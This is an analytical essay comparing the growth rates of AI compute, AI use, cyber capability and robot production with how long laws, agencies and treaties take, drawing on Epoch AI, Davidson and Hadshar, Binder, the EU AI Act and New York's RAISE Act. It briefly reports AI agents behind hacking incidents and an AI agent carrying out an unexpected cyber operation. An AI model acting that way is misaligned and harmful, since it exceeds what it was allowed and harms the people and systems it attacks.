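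In one of the paper's slower scenarios, training runs have hit power limits and no feedback loop takes hold, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, doubling about every five months. Over the two years of the licensing scheme, it would grow 25-fold, compared with 625-fold at the headline rate.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's newest chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. They could have produced about 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for requests with very long inputs, such as large coding jobs. Epoch required each user to receive at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed, a rough upper limit is 570 million copies running at once on short requests, or 14 million on long ones. Officials estimating how many AI agents could be at work therefore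 need to know what tasks the agents would be doing.

The capacity to run copies of an AI model grows about 3.4-fold a year, even if the model doesn't improve. Demand grows about tenfold a year by Epoch's rough indicators, and Epoch expects a shortage if both trends continue. Capacity would then limit how many copies people could run, unless models that need less computing power made up the shortfall.

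### How far and how deeply use has spread

The main objection to the claim that AI will outpace institutions is that its harms and benefits come from its use, which spreads slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and diffusion, which is the spread of a working technology into general use. Faster invention need not speed up the other two much. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. In fields where errors are dangerous, such as medicine, they expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further. They think society will have decades to adjust.

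Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that chatbots were already spreading much faster than this, because professionals could use them without waiting for their employers. Later that year, members of both camps published a joint article. They agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They still disagree, mainly about when such systems will exist.

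Surveys of firms are more consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI spreads slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. Large companies are moving faster. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

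The Census figure counts a firm that uses AI once a fortnight the same as one that uses it all day. The number of tokens processed is a better measure of how heavily AI is used. It has grown about tenfold a year at Google, and so has an estimate for all providers. Most of that growth must come from heavier use by existing users, or from features such as automatic search summaries, because the number of users has not grown nearly as fast. Some professions have also taken up AI very quickly. In April 2026, authors acknowledged using AI in 4% of new mathematics preprints. By August the share was 25%, though some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose it.

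The table shows what each trend would mean for a response that takes 24 months, if the trend continued.

| Quantity | Growth in a year | Doubling time (months) | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI (Census Bureau) | 1.35-fold | 28 | 1.8-fold |
| New computing capacity (Epoch AI) | 2.5-fold | 9 | 6-fold |
| Capacity to run a fixed model (Epoch AI) | 3.4-fold | 7 | 12-fold |
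| Tokens processed (Epoch AI) | 10-fold | 3.6 | 100-fold |
| Possible AI population (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*) | 25-fold | 2.6 | 625-fold |

A labour ministry that plans for three times today's number of AI adopters has nearly four years before the number exceeds its plan, while an office that monitors AI traffic and plans for three times today's volume has less than six months. Premise 1 therefore holds for the office but is doubtful for the ministry, at least until AI use within firms starts to change how many people they employ.

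### Effects that need few users

Some effects of AI don't depend on wide adoption. A cyberattack needs only one capable attacker, and its victims need not use AI at all. A few users can also find the flaws that attackers exploit. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and the company let selected partners use the model before its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A small group using AI had created work for everyone who runs the affected software. This much larger group had to install the repairs, at a speed that depended on ordinary staff and maintenance schedules.

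More vulnerabilities do not necessarily lead to more harm, and the early access was meant to let defenders fix flaws first. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents, but polls of individuals could miss attacks on companies, and three months is a short time. AI agents were also behind several hacking incidents in 2026, which shows that the ability was already usable outside a benchmark.

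For now, the companies that provide the most capable models can limit misuse by refusing dangerous requests or withdrawing access. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models in cyber ability by six to seven months. Once a comparable open model is available, a government can no longer contain a new cyber ability by ordering one provider to restrict access. A government that relies on such orders therefore has about half a year to prepare another response, even if most firms have still not adopted AI.

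## How fast robots could build more robots

An AI company with spare chips can copy a model in minutes, but a robot maker needs ore, motors, electricity and a factory to build another robot. Premise 1 is therefore harder to establish for physical production than for software. It would be easier to establish if machines did all the work of making more machines, including mining and construction. Production could then compound rapidly, which some writers call an industrial explosion, though nothing like this is happening yet.

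### What robot makers produce now

Most working robots are arms that weld, lift or assemble things in factories. The industry's association, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. The number in operation rose by 9%, or about 410,000, to 5 million, so roughly three in ten of the new robots replaced old ones.

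At 9% a year, the number of robots doubles in about eight years. The last doubling was somewhat faster. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) puts it at six years, and IFR's new total is more than double that of seven years earlier. IFR expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which means growth of about 7% a year from 2026. If the number of industrial robots grows 9% a year, an inspectorate that takes two years to respond would find about 19% more of them than when it began, which is well within an ordinary planning margin.

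Growth in robot installations varies widely between countries. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59% of the world total and 20% more than the year before, while installations fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. Most factories have room for many more robots. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) gives a world average of 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 1,066 in South Korea.

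Sales of humanoid robots, which are roughly human-shaped and can work in places designed for people, are growing much faster from a tiny base. Companies sold about 7,000 full-size models for commercial and professional use in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The research firm Smart Analytics Global, whose count includes smaller models, recorded 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 in the first half of 2025, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). At that rate, shipments double about every six months.

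Nobody knows the exact number, however. For the same half-year, the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). World Journal's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026) reports that two more firms, IDC and Frost & Sullivan, counted nearly 25,000 and 36,000. The highest figure is almost twice the lowest, so a government trying to forecast when humanoids will exceed its inspectors' capacity could be wrong by nearly one doubling, or about six months, because of the starting count alone.

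Few of these machines help to make anything. Many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or companies generating training data, IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Carmakers were testing single robots or tens of them. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026 but still described factory and warehouse use as proof of concept, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Many humanoids also need a person to steer them remotely, so they do not remove the need for a worker.

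Forecasts of humanoid robot shipments in 2030 range from about 500,000 (Smart Analytics Global) to 1.2 million (Bank of America). The lower forecast implies that shipments will double about every 16 months until then. Either level would create a lot of work for safety regulators, but neither would amount to an industrial explosion, because people would still be expanding production with investors' money.

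### Two estimates of the first doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar ask what would happen once AI could do people's cognitive work, and they expect three stages. They call their essay a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People on a building site or production line would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise them minute by minute and reorganise the site around them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the average worker's output, that better organisation could triple the average firm's output, and that moving office workers into manual jobs could double output again. They round the combined twelvefold increase to tenfold. This gain would happen only once, since there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. The estimate may also be too high, because the best firms may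 owe part of their lead to better machines or locations, which other firms can't get from AI advice.

In the second stage, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more robots. Factories would make the parts for the machines that make the parts, so the network of factories could reproduce itself, though no single robot would copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things out of tiny components. Small things, such as bacteria, are quicker to build, but this stage is much more speculative, and the case for the second stage does not depend on it.

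To estimate how quickly robots would double at the start of the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar take two routes. One begins with the capital that factories already use. If a factory worth $1 billion makes $1 billion worth of machinery and buildings a year, it reproduces its own value in a year. If it makes half as much, it needs two years. For US manufacturing in 2022, they give $2.6 billion of output from $5.4 billion of capital, citing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. They must mean trillions. More than 12 million Americans work in manufacturing, and $2.6 billion would be about $200 of output per worker in a whole year. The slip does not affect the ratio, which gives a doubling time of about two years. (The essay's summary table also prints the division upside down, though the worked figures have it the right way round.)

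The stock of machines would take two years to double if new ones stood idle until then. If each started work at once, doubling would take about 17 months, ignoring wear. Davidson and Hadshar also consider that complex factories often take more than a year to build, and that labour makes up about half of production costs, so robots would not be free. But factories without people could run day and night, and very capable AI managers might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Davidson and Hadshar's final estimate is about a year or less.

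The other way to estimate the pace is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn the price of another one. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night might do three times as much work, and twice that if AI directed it as well as the most productive people work. Its labour would then be worth $240,000 a year, so a robot that costs $100,000 would pay for a copy in about five months. But for the number of robots to double every five months, new factories would also have to go up within weeks, and a factory now takes a year or two to build. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

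They rightly put less weight on this second calculation. It values robot labour at today's wages, which would fall if millions of robots competed for the same jobs. Also, an owner who has earned $100,000 can buy another robot only if a factory has spare capacity to make it.

The essay's main text puts the initial doubling time at about a year, but its appendix, after moving from the hypothetical case to the real world, ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". The longer estimate fits the historical record better. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was strong. To double in one year, robots would have to grow faster than that while depending on many slower industries.

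### Whether the doublings would get faster

Even if the doubling time stayed at one year, robots would multiply six to eight times as fast as industrial robots do now. Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shorten as well, because things usually become cheaper to make as producers gain experience (the learning curve). They find that production must double about three times before costs halve in the economy as a whole, compared with two to ten times in agriculture and only a fifth of a doubling for computer chips. They found no trustworthy data for robots and think one to five doublings likely. If costs halve, the same factories can make twice as many machines, so the growth rate doubles.

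The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings.

| Doublings | Months for each | Years since the start | Stock compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 12 | 3 | 8 times |
| 4 to 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 64 times |
| 7 to 9 | 3 | 5.25 | 512 times |
| 10 to 12 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 4,096 times |

If the number of robots doubles in the first year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, twelve doublings take about 5.6 years, compared with twelve at a constant rate. They would take eight years if the growth rate doubled after every five doublings, and two years if it doubled after each one. This acceleration is especially hard for planners who rely on experience. If officials begin a two-year response at the start, the number of robots grows fourfold before it takes effect. If they begin it three years later,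 expecting fourfold growth again, the number grows 32-fold.

Doubling times can't keep shrinking like this for long. If the table's pattern continued, all later doublings, however many, would happen before the end of the sixth year. Davidson and Hadshar extend their own curves until humanoids use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the earth, which would mean a billion times more robots than today. By then, the number of robots doubles every few days in their cautious version and in less than a second in their most aggressive one, which is absurd. So they take their speed limit from animals. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. This shows that something complex can reproduce that quickly, but it doesn't show that engineers could build a factory system that does.

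Some economists doubt that growth would accelerate at all. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites evidence that research productivity is falling sharply, so each improvement takes more research than the last. This seems to undercut forecasts of explosive growth driven by research, the paper suggests. It also gives a reply from the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that growth can still accelerate as long as the returns to new ideas diminish slowly enough.

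Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains the mechanism behind that reply. Today an economy can double its machines but not its workers. If machines did the work, labour, capital and research effort could all grow as fast as output. Doubling everything would double output even without new ideas, and the extra research would increase it further. Epoch AI considers this strong but not conclusive evidence, because growth might run into bottlenecks other than labour. The dispute affects the later rows of the table much more than the first one. Robots could double every year without new ideas if existing factories, mines and power stations could reproduce themselves that fast.

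### The speed at which an economy could copy itself

The factory ratio that Davidson and Hadshar use covers only manufacturers, which buy ore, fuel and electricity from industries that have a great deal of capital of their own. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, includes the whole supply chain. It calculates the self-reproduction rate of the American economy, which is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Economists also call this the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who worked out how to compute it.

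Binder's data come from input-output tables, in which government statisticians record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. The calculation has four steps:

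1. For each of 398 industries, find what it uses up to make a dollar's worth of output. A carmaker uses steel, and a steelmaker uses ore and electricity.
2. Add the buildings and equipment that each industry needs, and how fast they wear out.
3. Replace the workers with robots and computers, and add those to each industry's needs.
4. Find the mix of industries in which everything can grow at the same rate with nothing left over.

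In symbols, the last step solves

x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where x is the list of every industry's yearly output. Ax is the part that other industries use up as materials, Dx replaces worn-out capital, Bx is the stock of capital needed to produce x, and g is the growth rate. Households get nothing in this version. To take an invented economy with a single industry, suppose it makes 100 machines a year, uses up 45 as materials and needs 15 to replace old ones. It has 40 left. If it takes 80 machines to make 100 a year, the stock grows by 40/80, a rate of 0.5 a year.

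For the United States, Binder estimates a continuously compounded growth rate of 0.56 a year if factories keep their present shifts, and a central figure of 0.788 if they run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation. At 0.788, the economy would double in about ten and a half months and be 2.2 times as large after a year. Tables for other rich countries give similar results. The doubling time agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of about a year, and is based on far better data.

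### What robots, delays, energy and consumption do to the rate

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and can earn that back in about six weeks, yet the economy in his model takes more than ten months to double because its growth depends on how fast steel mills, machine shops and power stations can expand. Free labour would raise the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85. In the model's fastest-growing economy, robots make up 1.4% of output, compared with about 20% for construction and 17% for machinery, so cheaper robots would speed up growth very little. The acceleration that Davidson and Hadshar describe also requires cheaper buildings, metals and machine tools.

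The table gives Binder's results for factories that run around the clock. Each row changes one thing, except the last two, which combine several changes.

| Assumption | Growth rate a year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 0.79 | 11 |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 |
| New buildings arrive 6 months late, equipment about 5 weeks late | 0.66 | 13 |
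| New buildings arrive 2 years late, equipment 6 months late | 0.46 | 18 |
| All energy from nuclear power | 0.50 | 17 |
| All energy from solar panels with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 18 |
| Dearer mining and fuel, plus delays | 0.59 | 14 |
| The same, with households consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 |

In his later article, Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. In his own results, however, the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18. That difference is significant for anyone trying to plan, though growth would still be very fast by historical standards.

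The cost of computing is the least certain of these inputs. Binder assumes that a computer needs about a million billion operations a second to match a human brain, but the plausible range for the estimate he uses spans a factor of 10,000. At that figure, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, would do the work of about 130 people and pay for itself within three weeks. If matching a brain took a hundred times as much computing, which is near the top of the range, the same server would do the work of one or two people and take more than five years to pay for itself.

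Chip-making could also hold up growth in a way the model doesn't capture. The model assumes that each dollar spent on electronics buys an average mix of components, but the most advanced chips need machines that only one company makes. In the model's favour, new AI computing capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year, which is faster than the whole economy grows in Binder's model. But some of that growth came from better chips rather than more factories, and the model assumes that technology doesn't improve. Chips may well limit growth in the first few years without changing the eventual rate much.

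Construction delays matter more when the economy grows faster. At an interest rate of 5%, taking two years to build a factory adds about 10% to its cost. In an economy that doubles every ten months, the materials used to build it could have multiplied more than fivefold in that time. Binder thinks robot crews could finish factories in three to six months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one or two years, and a power station or mine can take much longer.

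Energy is the tightest natural limit. Metals would become scarce only slowly, and having to use more expensive mines would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. But producing the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's recoverable oil, and burning enough coal to replace the oil would be disastrous for the climate. Switching to nuclear or solar power would lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half. The solar figure is probably optimistic, since it is based on four hours of battery storage, which is too little to run a factory overnight.

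Growth also slows when people consume output instead of reinvesting it. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double about every 20 months. He argues that the new factories would have enough customers, because giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

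That would create enough demand for a little over three doublings, provided that poor people can pay for the goods or governments pay for them. Further growth would have to come from new wants or from rivalry between companies and states, which already creates demand when armies at war order drones. Weak demand is therefore a better argument against a long industrial explosion than against the start of one.

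### Work that machines still cannot do

Davidson, Hadshar and Binder all measure time from the point when AI can do the work that people do. Nobody knows when that will be. Binder thinks current systems are not close, and writes that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. His growth rates therefore apply only if AI reaches that point. According to a note introducing the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible, but provide very little information about how likely it is.

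Binder argues that robots would follow quickly once AI could do every job that people now do at a computer. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, which is good evidence that a machine can do skilled physical work if something intelligent controls it, but weaker evidence that machines could do every job on a building site cheaply. LiveNews.co.nz lists remaining obstacles to humanoid robots, including safety standards, the cost of training and maintaining them, and the lack of a strong business case, especially in industry.

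If machines could do most tasks but not all, the remaining tasks might limit economic growth. Economists such as Charles Jones have built growth models in which this happens. As machines make some things very cheap, the tasks that still need people take up a growing share of costs. An economy can then automate almost all its work and still grow slowly, because output depends on every essential task, including those that machines can't do.

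Binder accepts that tasks only people can do may limit production, but thinks this matters less than economists expect. If people are still needed for one task in 20, workers who have lost their other tasks can move to that one, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. He expects someone to have automated the last tasks too by then. Growth of 20-fold is possible only if every worker can do the remaining task. If that task is repairing high-voltage equipment, and only today's electricians can do it, production cannot grow much until others have trained.

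Both sides can accept the arithmetic and still draw different conclusions. An economist interested in growth over a century would see a 20-fold rise that then stalls as a limit. But that rise is more than four doublings, and a regulator who has planned for three times today's factories would find the plan inadequate before the second doubling was complete. Bottlenecks therefore help institutions only if they appear early, before growth exceeds what regulators have planned for.

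The sceptics have more support from history. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about AI and explosive growth, the economist Matt Clancy points out that earlier technologies transformed economies without causing explosive growth. He still gives explosive growth some chance, because growth has sometimes accelerated and has exceeded 10% a year in some countries. None of those earlier technologies could replace the workers who made them, so the precedent is weak evidence about an economy in which machines do all the work, but better evidence about the years before that, when people still do much of it.

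### Why the first doubling takes years

Even if AI could do all human work tomorrow, growth would start slowly, because today's economy makes too little of the machinery and metal that fast growth requires. Machinery is 1.1% of American output and would have to be about 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Primary metals would have to rise from 0.6% to nearly 7%. There are hardly any autonomous robots, and the machine tools needed to make them are also scarce.

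The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition. An imaginary planner decides how much each industry should invest, while households keep consuming as much as they do now. In the model, machinery and metals double within months. Of the industries that matter for growth, electricity and other utilities take longest to double, because they are already large and expensive to expand. Binder uses them as the best single guide to the size of the whole economy.

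With current shift patterns, utilities take 4.3 years to double. Working around the clock cuts that to 2.4 years, but construction delays raise it to about four years. If the economy saves half its output and new capital arrives half a year late, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3 years. With less saving and longer delays, the first doubling could take nearly seven years.

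Starting with far less investment delays the doubling by only about seven years in a simpler version of the model, where investors build a separate automated economy. If they invest 13% of national income, about what Americans now spend on physical capital, output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. The delay is short because the automated sector grows quickly by itself, even when it starts small.

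The real transition could be slower than the modelled one. Investors have less foresight than an ideal planner, and they would bid against one another for machinery and construction workers. Power lines, mines and reactors need permits and then have to be built, and half a year leaves little time for both. Binder accepts that regulation would slow robot production but doubts it could stop it everywhere. The transition could also be faster, because companies may have built many robot factories before AI can do all human work.

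The number of robots would grow much faster than the economy. In the round-the-clock version, without construction delays, it starts near zero and passes 20 million in about four years. If it started at 50,000, roughly the number of humanoids Counterpoint expects for 2026, it would double about every five and a half months. Binder notes that Epoch AI considers production of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 plausible if demand surges. That is several times higher than even the highest of the market forecasts, which do not assume such a surge.

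The time an institution gains from the slow start therefore depends on what it regulates. If an electricity regulator needed two years to respond, its response would take effect before the first doubling was complete. Over the same two years, robots that doubled every five and a half months would multiply about 20-fold. An inspectorate that had hired enough staff for three times the present number of robots would have too few inspectors within nine months.

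The extra time also helps institutions much less if they wait for proof before acting. Suppose a government needs four years to pass a law on automated factories and put it into effect. If it starts when AI can first do all human work, electricity output will have almost doubled by the time the law takes effect. If it waits to start until output has doubled, output will more than triple from that level before the law takes effect.

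Officials could shorten that wait by watching the industries that change first. In Binder's model, the machinery and metals industries double within months, while electricity use and total output change late. A jump in orders for machine tools, especially from firms that are hiring few workers, would be an earlier sign that machines had begun to build more machines. It could give a government several more years of warning than electricity figures would.

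## How long laws, agencies and treaties take

Several years of warning would not be enough for a government that needs longer to pass and enforce a law. In some well-known cases, much of the delay came before anyone had drafted a bill or after legislators had voted. People who defend Premise 2, which holds that institutions respond slowly, usually point instead to how long parliaments take.

### The European Union's AI Act

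The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It also places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses the Act as an example of rulemaking that takes years while the technology changes in months.

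In 2017, EU leaders called for a "sense of urgency" about AI and other new trends, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021). The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published a paper on its policy options in February 2020 and proposed a law fourteen months later. The later dates in the table come mainly from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

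| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2017 | EU leaders call for action |
| 19 February 2020 | Commission sets out policy options |
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| 9 December 2023 | Council and Parliament agree on a text |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | First bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for the most advanced models apply |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the amendment |
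| 27 July 2026 | Amendment enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the duties for the most advanced models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to stand-alone systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to systems built into products |

The Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force. The original timetable then gave companies and officials 24 months to prepare for the high-risk rules on stand-alone systems, so authorisation would have been the longest stage for those systems. Carrying out the law now takes longer than authorising it did, because the amendment extended those 24 months to 40, and products such as lifts and medical devices have 48.

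The postponement was mainly due to late technical standards. A standard turns a general requirement, such as accuracy, into something an engineer can test, and a company that follows an official one can presume that its system complies. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was in force, and set a first deadline of 30 April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline, and many governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies.

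The amendment moved much faster. It entered into force eight months after the Commission proposed it, and six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. CFG had predicted that the Act would be difficult to amend. Legislators had a fixed deadline and a much narrower text this time, and they mostly agreed to delay rules. But they also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban applies from 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission's proposal. The same institutions can evidently work several times as fast when changing an existing law.

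Under the new timetable, a company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline may keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. If sales double every few months, most units in use could soon be ones sold after the deadline but exempt from the requirements. The exemption ends when the company changes the design significantly, which makers of AI products may do often. For robots and other machinery, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into a separate law on machine safety, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

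### Starting late and finishing first

The Commission proposed the Act nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* reports that the Council added provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022 and that Parliament's version of June 2023 covered generative models such as ChatGPT. If legislators had passed the Commission's draft within a year, they would have had to amend it almost at once.

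Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, but for the first year the European Commission could not punish those that failed to. Its AI Office spent that year discussing compliance with companies and preparing to use its powers, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission can now demand information and access to a model, order changes, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn. It gained these powers days after the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation, according to Soares (2026), *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

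The next time something goes wrong, the Commission will not need a new law, so it can skip most of the authorising stage, but other delays will remain. When a national authority asks the AI Office to take up a case against a system that only the Office supervises, the Office has four months to say whether it will. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it will more than double in those four months.

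New York's RAISE Act, which also covers developers of the most advanced models, looks much quicker. Legislators introduced the bill in March 2025 and passed it in June. The governor signed it in December after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, 22 months after the bill was introduced. But counting from the release of ChatGPT, New York's duties will have taken 49 months to arrive, compared with 32 for the EU's. New York's legislators worked faster but started later, while the EU already had a bill it could add new rules to. New York's law should shorten the noticing stage in future, because developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

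Treaties can take far longer. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Diplomats in Geneva set up a working group in 1980 and finished the text in September 1992. The treaty entered into force in April 1997, after 65 countries had ratified it, and gave its members ten years to destroy their stocks. The United States was the last member to finish destroying its declared stockpile, in July 2023, sixteen years after the deadline.

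| | Noticing | Deciding | Authorising | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | 2 to 3 years | 14 months | 39 months | 40 or 48 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | 27 months since ChatGPT, including deciding | (included in noticing) | 9 months | 12 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | None, since armies had used gas on a large scale since 1915 | 12 years | 4 years 8 months | 26 years |

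The boundaries between stages are rough, because legislators are still deciding what they want while they authorise it. But the AI Act and the treaty both took longest to carry out, and a faster parliament would not have shortened that stage. For the AI Act, standards bodies had to agree on tests. For the treaty, engineers had to destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of poison without hurting anyone. In New York, most of the time passed before anyone introduced a bill.

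The AI Act's rules for products will have taken 87 months to go from proposal to application. In that time, the number of industrial robots would nearly double at its present growth of 9% a year, while new AI computing capacity, growing 2.5-fold a year, would increase about 800-fold. That timetable is adequate for industrial robots but much too slow for AI computing capacity, unless the rules work however much capacity is added.

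### Rules that depend on a number

The Chemical Weapons Convention took a long time, but it has kept up with new weapons. It covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, so it applied to new nerve agents as soon as chemists made them. Several AI laws depend instead on the amount of computing used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to the most advanced class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. New York's law sets its threshold at 10^26.

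Bengio and colleagues use such thresholds to illustrate that AI capabilities can improve within months, while legislation takes years. Developers have recently gained a lot from inference scaling, or letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers. That extra computing does not count towards the thresholds. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used model built around this method, six weeks after the AI Act entered into force.

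*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold ties a duty to inference. In its hypothetical example, an ability requires 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but a model that reasons for longer or tries many answers might reach it with 10^24. The second model would fall below both the European and New York thresholds.

The loophole is limited because, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains, many methods of inference scaling reach a plateau that extra computing cannot overcome. Someone who gave a model like GPT-4 a hundred thousand times its usual computing power might waste most of it until researchers found better methods. The paper suggests keeping the threshold of 10^26 and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from longer reasoning.

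In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter. They call training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk" but do not expect its link to risk to break abruptly. They also recommend revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). No legislature could pass a new law that often, but an agency might manage it. The AI Act lets the Commission itself change the threshold and place a model that falls below it in the most advanced class. The American ozone law lacked this kind of clause. The clause won't help if the Commission fails to notice that a smaller model has become dangerous.

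### Liu's three lags

For robots, noticing may be the hardest stage. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, argues that governments could fall behind embodied AI, which is AI that controls a physical body such as a robot. Liu, who directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, divides the delay into three lags and proposes a way to measure each:

1. Observational lag covers noticing both where companies deploy robots and how the robots change people's tasks. Researchers could measure how often companies report, how old the data are, and what share of deployments the reports cover.
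2. Institutional lag runs from the moment someone verifies a signal to the start of a substantive response.
3. Distributive lag runs from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the people affected.

Liu counts a response as substantive only if authorities change an enforceable obligation, open a formal regulatory or competition review, activate a funded programme, or deliver material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. If the EU leaders' call in 2017 was a verified signal, the EU's institutional lag on AI was about seven years, because the 2020 policy paper would not count as a substantive response.

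Distributive lag is a delay in getting help to workers. It doesn't fit neatly into the four stages of a response, because help may arrive late even if the authorities can see every robot and regulate it promptly. Unemployment benefits, for example, usually start only after someone has lost a job, whereas robots may first reduce that person's hours or pay.

Liu illustrates observational lag with a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while people continue to pick and pack them. Everyone keeps their job, so employment figures stay the same, even though the work has changed and the employer may soon need fewer hours of it. Robot statistics don't help much, because they don't show which tasks the machines took over or whether those machines run on general AI models. China's 2026 standards for humanoid robots don't require companies to report this information regularly. Even a government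 that responds quickly to every deployment it knows about may be far behind if companies report only a tenth of them.

Liu does not claim that the gap already exists. He admits that data on the deployment of robots with general AI models "remain thin", and that most of these systems are still in research, trials or early commercial use. He describes how to test premise 2 for robots but does not carry out the test, as he gives no measured value for any of the three lags. His proposals, including triggers for help to workers, depend on better reporting.

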